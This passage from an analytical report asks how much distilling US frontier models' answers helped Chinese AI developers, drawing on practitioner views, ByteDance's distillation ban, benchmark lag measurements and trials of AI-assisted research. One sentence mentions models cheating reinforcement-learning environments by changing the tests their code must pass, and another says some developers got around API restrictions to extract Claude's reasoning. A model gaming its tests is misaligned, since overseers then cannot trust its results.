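The timing of the reported copying doesn't settle whether it helped Chinese developers catch up. On Epoch AI's index, as SCSP reads it from a chart, the gap between the best US and Chinese models was about 3 points in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and about 9 points in November 2025. The US agencies date most of the campaigns to the second half of 2025 and later, so the gap was narrowest before most of the reported copying and had widened by the time it was well under way. But data collected in late 2025 would show up only in the models of 2026, and Kimi K3 is 5 points behind Claude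 Fable 5. The gap might also have grown faster without any copying, because the US companies were adding computing power quickly.

CNAS also argues that, for capable, well-funded companies in a fierce market, it would be "a remarkable strategic error" to go to such lengths for nothing. This is a reasonable argument that copying helps, but it gives little indication of how much, because the answers are so cheap. By the estimate in the table, MiniMax's answers would have cost $1 million to $3 million at the illustrative price, and bulk subscriptions would have brought that down. For a company with annualised revenue of about $800 million, even a small improvement to its next model would repay that.

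CNAS concedes that test results can't settle how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of coding and science than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could cause this, since coding skill is probably easier to extract, but so could companies with few chips concentrating on the skills that customers pay for. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told the House Select Committee on China that the distillation campaigns are serious but "do not fully explain" the Chinese companies' progress. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

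The direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the base model nor its private training data, and the distilled answers are scattered among several US providers. CNAS adds that runs on this scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In October, Anthropic claimed to have cut the data distillers collect by 90 percent or more. That might have provided a cheaper test, since Chinese models that start training this winter should fall further behind if copying is the core of their development. But the US rule on rented chips took effect five weeks after Anthropic's claim, and a shortage of chips would also make those models fall further behind.

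## What people who train models say about its value

Outsiders can't measure how much distillation helped a Chinese flagship model, because they would have to train it both with and without a rival's answers. People who build models can make a better estimate, because they have watched their own models respond to such data. They largely agree on the stage of training at which it helps, but not on how much of the finished model's ability comes from it. Nearly all of them stand to gain or lose from government policy on distillation. Their accounts are most useful when they describe their own practice or admit something awkward, and least useful when they guess what a competitor would have built without the data.

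### The cold-start argument

In June 2026, Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra, made the fullest case against the importance of distillation. He was answering the claim that Chinese progress would stall if US companies cut off access to their models. Zyphra distills from other companies' models, so it has a commercial interest in governments leaving the practice alone.

Millidge still thinks answers from a frontier model are an excellent way past what developers call a cold start. A model that has never seen worked reasoning solves few hard problems, so there is little for reinforcement learning to reward. He thinks a student model needs relatively few of these answers, especially if the developer mixes them in early.

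He argues that the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. In his experience, this can build on a weak start in surprisingly few steps. Losing access to Claude or GPT would therefore barely affect this stage.

A developer can also get past the cold start without a teacher model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, though Millidge concedes that the training was less efficient and the result slightly odd. Microsoft has done the same with a recent model, but he doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from its data, because the internet is now full of them. The fallback is rejection sampling, in which the model tries each problem many times, a checker keeps the successful attempts, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those and repeats the process. This takes more compute but needs no outside model.

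Data from human experts could also replace the distilled data. Western developers spend billions of dollars on data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay specialists in mathematics, science, medicine and finance to solve tasks and write down their reasoning. Millidge describes this as Western companies distilling from humans, while Chinese companies distill from Western ones and from each other. He says China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, but its developers prefer models because they are far cheaper and less trouble to use, and the data is about as good. On this view, cutting off distillation would raise the cost of data without slowing Chinese companies much.

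Millidge's argument about human experts is his weakest, and he admits he doesn't know the Chinese data industry well. The investor Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, recalls a Chinese team that tried local data vendors and gave up because the quality was poor. Zhang Chi, who worked at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, until early 2026 and now teaches at Peking University, once expected China's lower wages to give it more data. He told Into Asia, in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, that US companies hire labellers around the world and seem to get better work.

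The market may be changing, though. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Florian Brand say the Chinese developers they visited in April 2026 seemed to use very little outside data. By July they were hearing of new Chinese data companies and of developers who wanted to buy data. Brand, who works at the US company Prime Intellect, warns against taking everything their hosts said at face value.

### Lambert's mixed view

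Nathan Lambert agrees with Millidge about reinforcement learning but gives distilled data more credit. He has a stake too, since strict rules on distillation would hurt the small developers he speaks for. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he discloses that the Olmo models he helped build were distilled from a mix of open and closed models. He has since left the Allen Institute for AI, and in October he introduced Trillium Labs, which promotes open science at the frontier.

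In February he called the benefits of distillation "jagged". A developer without a full training pipeline for a skill can get a massive boost from a leading model's answers, while one that already has a pipeline gets less. He thought Claude was an especially valuable teacher for agentic work because no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at it, but he expected that advantage to fade within months. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect and were probably the work of a small team, but that the far larger volumes taken by MiniMax and Moonshot could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. He didn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training, or expect its effect to show up clearly in how many months they lag.

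Lambert also treats paying for a model's answers as a substitute for chips. Generating synthetic data takes a lot of compute, and the Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU hours on a government supercomputer and through donated cloud credits to do it. A company with money but too few chips can pay for a rival's API instead, without committing to a large cluster. By this account, part of what a Chinese developer gets from Claude is computing time it could also get by renting more chips.

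By the summer Lambert had moved closer to Millidge's view. The technology writer Ben Thompson had claimed that distillation takes place during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Lambert replied, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that Chinese developers can't afford to use the strongest models as teachers at that stage and would gain little if they did. He thinks distilled data is most useful when a model enters a new domain, such as the research-level physics of the CritPt benchmark, where US companies are far ahead. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, distilled examples account for a smaller share of the final performance.

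Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and a smaller, unexpected one often worked better. If commercial developers find the same, they could replace some of what they take from Claude or GPT with answers from open-weight models. But Lambert also explains that some Chinese models say they are Claude because their developers got around the API's restrictions to extract Claude's reasoning and trained on it. Those developers evidently thought the reasoning was worth the trouble.

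### The case that copying saves time and research cost

Interconnects quotes Anthropic as claiming that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. Anthropic sells the model that rivals are copying, and it gave no figures for the time or cost saved.

The reasoning behind the claim is stronger than the claim itself. Reinforcement learning is a search in which many attempts fail, and the leader spends compute on all of them. Once the leader's model has learned a skill, its answers mostly contain the approaches that worked, and a student model can learn those directly. Hindustan Times compares this to a student who learns faster with a tutor than alone.

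This answers Millidge's main point, because even if the large gains come from reinforcement learning, some of the follower's gains can come from the leader's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's own comparison supports this, since the 32-billion-parameter model did far better on AIME after training on R1's answers than after its own reinforcement learning. The data is therefore worth much more than a slightly quicker start, at least for a mid-sized student whose teacher shows its full reasoning.

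Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises a Chinese report by the journalist Luo Yihang, whose sources are anonymous. According to the report, some members of ByteDance's Seed laboratory proposed distilling from frontier models around the end of 2025, as US companies were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They wanted to learn from the outputs which approaches already worked, so that they would not have to use scarce compute trying every possible one. The researchers had no obvious reason to flatter US companies, so this is better evidence than Anthropic's statement, although it is second-hand.

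Anthropic's behaviour also shows that it takes the threat seriously. Hindustan Times reports that its new defences may cost it about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. A company would be unlikely to accept that loss if it thought the copying was harmless. Anthropic may still overestimate the harm, and it also gives national security as a reason for the defences.

### Statements by Musk, DeepSeek and Tang Jie

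On 30 April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk first replied that AI companies generally distill one another. When pressed for a yes or no, he answered "Partly", according to Interconnects, or "partially", according to Bernama's *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models* (2026).

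Musk admitted this under oath and against his own interest, so there is little reason to doubt it. His remark about the rest of the industry is less reliable because it made xAI's conduct look normal. He didn't say how much data xAI used or how much it helped. Lambert considers xAI probably the largest and most successful company to distill from competitors, so the practice isn't confined to small or Chinese developers.

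DeepSeek's account of its training data is a partial denial. It is also partly an admission against the company's interest, since DeepSeek volunteered that its pretraining data unintentionally included answers from OpenAI's models, picked up from the web. But the account covers only the pretraining of one base model, not the later V3 and R1 updates, for which the US agencies' accusations are more plausible. Outsiders also can't inspect the data to check it.

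Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, told a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that "our gap might still be widening" because American models are mostly closed, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* instead gives his reason as the number of models that US companies have not released. If that version is right, he was warning about the lead US companies hold in unreleased models, which customers cannot distill.

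Tang's warning carries some weight because Zhipu had just listed its shares, and the head of a newly listed company usually has reason to sound confident. But he offered no measurement, and he spoke about six months before Moonshot released Kimi K3. He also didn't mention distillation, so people who quote him to show that copying fails, or that only copying keeps China close, are adding a claim he didn't make.

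### Are the first working examples a bottleneck?

Millidge says that getting a first signal is rarely what holds up reinforcement learning, while Lambert thinks a rival's examples are very useful in a new domain. The difference depends largely on how often the model already succeeds. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

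$$1-(1-p)^N$$

and it needs $1/p$ attempts on average to produce one worked example.

The table compares the cost of making examples by rejection sampling with the cost of buying them from a teacher that succeeds on the first attempt. It assumes each attempt takes 10,000 tokens at the illustrative price of $10 per million. The last column uses Lambert's figure of roughly a million prompts for a fine-tuning set.

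| Source of the example | Attempts per success | Cost per example | Cost of a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model, succeeds 1 percent of the time | 100 | $10 | $10 million |
| Own model, succeeds 0.01 percent of the time | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1 billion |
| Teacher, succeeds every time | 1 | $0.10 | $100,000 |

The real costs would be much smaller, because a developer pays less than the sale price for its own attempts and its success rate rises as it trains on the first successes, but the pattern should still hold. A strong model in a familiar subject can produce its own examples at a tolerable price, as DeepSeek's large base model did in the R1-Zero experiment. A teacher helps far more when the model is weak or almost never solves the problems. Millidge is probably right about the mathematics and code that reinforcement learning already handles well, and Lambert is probably right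 about new subjects, where a leader is also most likely to be ahead.

### Can a rival copy environments and checks?

A teacher model's answer shows how to solve a task but doesn't include the program that checks other attempts. Millidge thinks the real difficulties lie in building such programs and training with them. Developers need varied environments that a model can't cheat, for instance by changing the tests its code is supposed to pass, and checkers that seldom mark a good answer wrong. They also have to correct for the bias that arises when a slightly outdated copy of the model generates the attempts while training continues. He thinks a company has to develop these abilities itself.

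Tang Jie said users of Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model complained that it couldn't build a game in the style of Plants vs. Zombies from one request. Zhipu responded by collecting many programming environments for reinforcement learning and adding some supervised examples. He didn't say where the examples came from, but collecting the environments was separate work.

The other side can reply that a strong public model also writes tasks and grades answers, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek used Claude to do. This gives a developer more tasks and graded answers, but the developer still has to find out which tasks are too easy, which graders are unreliable and which loopholes its model will exploit. It can learn this only by training its own model on them. Lambert says that good prompts, especially those with carefully designed environments, are often the hardest part to get.

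Laggards can buy environments too. A LessWrong post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, lists bought environments and distillation as separate ways Chinese models benefit from the United States. Knowing that something works also saves effort. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said at the Beijing conference that once others have shown that a method works, Chinese teams can usually work it out within months. Blocking distillation would leave both routes open.

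### ByteDance's decision not to distill

ByteDance is the closest example of a developer trying to do without distillation. According to Pekingnology, it barred text from OpenAI's GPT models from its training data in April 2023. Researchers asked for an exception after DeepSeek's R1, again over the Blackwell chips, and a third time after Kimi K3. The third time, they offered to use only open-weight models, but ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, refused that too. He told staff to accept "delayed gratification", according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation*, which cites Chinese state-backed media.

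Hindustan Times reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang, acknowledged that the company's ban on distillation was causing it to fall behind. Moonshot, a much smaller company that US officials accuse of distilling from Claude, has meanwhile built a stronger language model than ByteDance's. Zhang's acknowledgment is probably the best testimony for the value of distillation, because he was defending the ban and had reason to play down its drawbacks.

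Other people who know the company explain its lag differently. Zhang Chi mainly blames slow iteration. He guesses that ByteDance needs half a year for a full round of training, against a rumoured three months at Google, and attributes this to chips and weaker software infrastructure. He also says that "we sort of spent too much time on distillation". If he meant ByteDance and not Chinese developers in general, the ban did not stop all distillation. The company seems to have worried about this too, since in 2023 it tested its models for signs that annotators had secretly used GPT.

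Zhang Yiming's reason for the ban was that distillation can keep closing the gap but makes it hard to get ahead. Xu suggests that cutting Chinese companies off might even help them in the long run, by forcing them to learn the techniques they now skip. ByteDance's researchers wanted the data and its founder thought refusing it had a drawback, but neither could say how many months of progress the data was worth, because Seed hasn't trained the same model with and without it.

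## The measured gap between leaders and followers

Outsiders can test released models to measure how many months a follower trails the leader. For the best Chinese models of 2026, the gap ranges from about two to eight months, depending on the test and the date of measurement. If public models help followers catch up substantially, the gap should shrink when copying gets easier and grow when it gets harder.

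### Turning scores into months

Measuring a lag starts with one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into such a score. Let $S(t)$ be the best follower's score on day $t$, and $F(d)$ the best score that any released model had reached by day $d$. The lag on day $t$ is then

$$L(t) = t - d^*, \qquad d^* = \text{the last day on which } F(d) \le S(t)$$

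Small differences in score can change the measured lag by months. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94. OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scored 150.00, so by the scores alone GLM-5.1 was at least eight months behind. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been measured from the release of the next model to take the lead.

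Epoch AI allows for error in the scores by drawing many random resamples of its benchmark results and recalculating the index for each. It treats a follower as level with an older model if the follower wins in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This generous rule gives an average lag of four months for open-weight models between January and May 2026. Requiring a strictly higher score would make it six.

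The lag also grows on days when nobody releases anything. Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer, tracks open-weight models on a fixed early version of the Artificial Analysis index, whose tests often change. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was released 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, though neither model had changed. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, so its figure includes this growth between releases, while Raschka's release-day figures leave it out.

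### The lag since 2023

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, between January 2023 and October 2025. Its 2026 figures are four months and 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, a gap Epoch AI calls slightly larger. This is weak evidence of a change, because the second period covers only five months and a handful of releases. The index scale has also shifted. In October 2025, Epoch AI described 7 points as similar to the distance from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, but those two models are less than 3 points apart in the 2026 edition.

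The two periods also involve different companies. Some earlier open-weight models came from Meta, which has plenty of chips. Its Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, by Raschka's count. The top open-weight models of early 2026 came from Moonshot and Zhipu, which have far fewer chips.

The gap between the best US and Chinese models has moved much more. SCSP's readings of Epoch AI's chart start at roughly 26 points in September 2023. The gap was 3 points in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025, and 5 points now separate Claude Fable 5 from Kimi K3. Single releases account for much of the movement. DeepSeek-V3 trailed o1 by almost 10 points at the end of December 2024, and R1 removed most of that gap a few weeks later. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 with a score of 153.5, nearly 8 points above Alibaba's Qwen3, which had trailed GPT-5 by only about 4.

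The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about 8 months behind the US frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. 80,000 Hours reported in December that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian points out that evaluations have put China behind all year while people kept describing it as catching up.

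*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking skills, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. The longer one comes from simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI treats it as weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than tasks.

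Newer cyber results don't clearly extend that trend. Zhipu judged its next model, GLM-5.3, so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee conclude that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in cybersecurity, because a US developer found GLM-5.3 comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building exploits. But Mythos Preview was five months older, which is close to six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on a cyber index in October. That index uses different tests from AISI's, so the two results don't show that the lag has grown again.

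### One model with several lags

Three groups measured GLM-5.2 within about a month of its release on 16 June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported the shortest gap, using the Artificial Analysis index.

| Measure | Earlier US model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Single cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
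| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

One reason for the spread is that developers tune models to well-known tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. The lag was eight months on CAISI's benchmarks, which CAISI committed to before seeing any results and which included some that weren't public. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* also found that, across many models, public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may arise because private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions,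 and a poorly configured host can lower the score.

On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software tools from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, against 78 for GPT-5.5 and 80 for Mythos Preview. The gap was much smaller on a public set of competition mathematics problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100.

Tests that have become too easy also hide real gaps. CAISI estimates an ability $\theta_i$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta_j$ for each task, so that the model's chance of solving the task is

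$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

The April evaluation reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by $10^{460/400}$, or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. On an easy task that DeepSeek's model solves 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.8 percent of the time, so the same difference in ability appears as less than 3 percentage points.

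Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that Chinese models trailed US ones by only 3 percent on the benchmark LiveBench, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Much of this narrowing occurs because a gap in percentages shrinks as both models near the top of a test, even if the lag in months stays the same. Also in October, Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber skills.

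Private tests are probably a better guide to general ability than public ones, since nobody can train on them. On the private tests, the best Chinese models of mid-2026 were six to eight months behind the leaders.

### What a steady lag can and can't show

If followers advanced mostly by copying, their progress would depend on the leaders' releases. The lag would stay short even if the leaders' compute advantage grew, but it would lengthen when leaders cut off access. If copying contributed little, the lag would depend on each side's compute and methods, and access rules would hardly affect it.

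A constant lag could arise with or without distillation. If leaders and followers increase their compute at the same rate, the lag stays fixed, whether or not distillation gives followers a fixed saving. In Epoch AI's April essay, Anson Ho attributes the steady lag to a steady compute gap, guessing that the overall gap hasn't changed much. He also says that the gap in training compute alone has widened somewhat. That would slightly favour the view that distillation helps followers keep up, since something must have offset the widening, but copying is only one possible explanation.

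The Institute for Progress expects Chinese companies to lag by 13 months without distillation, twice the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours reports. If both figures are right, everything that helps Chinese companies catch up together shortens the expected lag by about half. Distillation accounts for only part of that reduction, alongside published research, bought data, leaked ideas and good engineering.

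This estimate would not hold if algorithmic progress were faster. If algorithms improved at the disputed rate of 60-fold each year while compute grew fivefold each year, a 16-fold compute gap would amount to a lag of under six months, leaving nothing to attribute to distillation.

Compute also predicts individual companies' scores poorly. Epoch AI lists index scores alongside estimates of the arithmetic operations each developer used in training, and labels the two US estimates below as speculative.

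| Model | Released | Index score | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 145.6 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | December 2025 | 144.6 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

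Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute as Qwen3 and scored only 1.6 points higher, which suggests that compute alone doesn't determine how models rank. The four Chinese models are within 2 points of one another. This could be because their developers learned from the same US models and from each other's open releases. But the developers also used almost the same amount of compute, which could explain the similar scores too.

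Published papers and researchers who change jobs would produce the same pattern. A company that falls behind may also release its weights to win users, in which case its models would be open because they trail. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release, the longest lag among the models HeadTopics lists. Amazon doesn't lack money or chips, so a shortage of compute can't be the only reason open models lag.

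A steady lag also means that the leader stays ahead. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. Epoch AI adds that the real lead is probably longer than the measured one, because its index can cover only models with enough public test results and leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models. The minimum lag set by release dates also limits how far copying could shorten the lead. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which network defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

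### When OpenAI hid its reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and showed customers only summaries of its reasoning, which should have held followers back if they needed the full traces. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. HeadTopics gives R1's lag as 130 days, which is the time between the two releases.

Hiding the reasoning traces didn't keep OpenAI ahead for long. R1 lagged by 130 days, longer than Llama 3.1's 71 days and the three-month average of that period, but OpenAI's secrecy was only one obstacle, since DeepSeek also had to work out a new training method. R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher model, which suggests how DeepSeek could have managed without the traces.

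This case is limited evidence about the effect of hiding reasoning traces. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of copying its models, and if DeepSeek got around the restriction, the traces weren't fully hidden. OpenAI also sold access to the summaries and final answers throughout. Nobody knows when R1 would have come out if OpenAI had shown everything. It might have arrived in December, in which case hiding the traces delayed it by only one month.

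The narrow gap of January 2025 also came at an unusual time. According to Epoch AI, developers were then rushing to adopt reasoning, which raised efficiency far more than most other innovations. DeepSeek adopted it early and the gap fell to about 3 points, but a company gains from adopting a new method only once.

From January 2025, R1 showed its complete reasoning to everyone for free. If a shortage of reasoning traces had mainly held followers back, the gap should have kept closing that year, but it widened to about 9 points by November. R1's traces could bring a weaker model up towards R1's level, but OpenAI and Google went on to release much stronger models.

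### Skills that public models refuse to show

Another check is to compare the gap across skills. If buying answers matters much, followers should be furthest behind in skills whose answers they can't buy. Cyber attacks may be one such skill, because the public versions of leading US models have safeguards that block some requests for exploits.

Kimi K3 fits this prediction. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the two institutes asked it to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It never achieved the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest US models, with their safeguards switched off, did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall on the benchmark, compared with 76 percent for those models. In a simulated company network, it reached step 17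 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the US models. On the general index, however, Kimi K3 was only 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall.

GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern. On CAISI's tests it trailed the frontier by four months in cyber skills, which are supposedly harder to copy, and by six months overall. Zhipu may have trained harder on security work than Moonshot did. Two models with conflicting results aren't enough to establish whether cyber skills are harder to copy, and the Kimi K3 estimate relies on one benchmark and one simulated network.

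### Tighter access in 2026

In 2026 the US companies exposed copying campaigns, closed accounts and added new defences, but the lag has not visibly lengthened yet. By Raschka's count, the lag at release was 95 days for Kimi K3 in July and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April to six months for GLM-5.2 in June, though the two models come from different companies.

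It is too early to expect tighter access to have affected the gap. Access didn't tighten much in the first half of the year, since the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, which it links to Alibaba, ran from April to June, after the February disclosures. Anthropic announced its strongest defences on 12 October, about three weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so Moonshot must have collected nearly all of that model's training data before the announcement. If collecting answers takes one month and training takes three, as in the earlier example, the first models to fully reflect the October defences would arrive in February 2027.

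By then the chip rule of 19 November will also have affected training. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that the lag may grow to as much as nine months because of both the distillation crackdown and the chip restrictions.

Comparing companies could help separate the effect of the October defences against distillation from that of the chip rule. ByteDance says it doesn't distill from rivals, so the defences should barely affect it, but the chip rule applies to it as it does to Moonshot and Zhipu. If those two fell behind ByteDance during 2027, that would suggest that losing Claude's answers had slowed them. However, ByteDance also has much more money to replace rented chips, which could produce the same result. The chip rule doesn't apply to American developers of open-weight models, so if they kept pace with the frontier while Chinese developers fell back,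 that would suggest the chip rule was the cause.

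## Trials and field studies of AI help with AI research

A company that can no longer train on Claude's answers can still ask Claude, or another public model, for help with its research, such as cleaning training data or explaining a published method. Current agents such as Claude Code can also read and edit the company's files, run the program and try again if it fails.

A laggard probably can't learn more about a developer's unpublished recipes from its public model than from a well-read outsider, because the developer has little reason to put them in the training data. The laggard also needs chips to run the experiments the model suggests. It is uncertain how useful the model's other help is, because researchers have mostly measured help with ordinary programming, and the figures on AI research itself come largely from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are leaders.

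### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known early trial found that AI made programmers slower. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran it between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, says the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. This is a good reason to discount self-reported gains, including those from AI companies.

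METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were now 18 percent faster with AI, and the new ones were 4 percent faster. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower for the returning developers and from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower for the new ones.

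METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people who expected most from AI avoided the trial, some of them refusing to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

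METR then surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3 (METR, May 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the longest field study, followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (sets of code changes added to the shared codebase). The company paid for AI tools without limits, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than an average.

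The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase would have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer adopted AI and kept growing with use. In their main estimate, AI raised output in April 2026 to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

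The company also had to check the extra code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that automated tools reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, though this is a coarse measure of quality.

Adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. AI companies mostly work in recent code, so the larger gain is probably more relevant to them. The help is also cheap. By April 2026 the company spent $856 a month per developer on Claude Code. At that rate, a laggard with 500 engineers would pay about $5 million a year, less than one percent of MiniMax's annualised revenue.

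More pull requests don't necessarily mean more progress, though. The study counts changes to a customer-service product but doesn't measure their value. In AI research, the slow part may be waiting for experiments to finish.

### Agents that attempted whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data.

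The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could use through Anthropic's API. Each had six days, $3,000 of API credit, further credit for renting GPUs, and full use of a computer and the web. The team stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, give the agents an extra 24 hours, and ask them to make their papers more readable.

The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing system directory. Nine of the eleven people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors.

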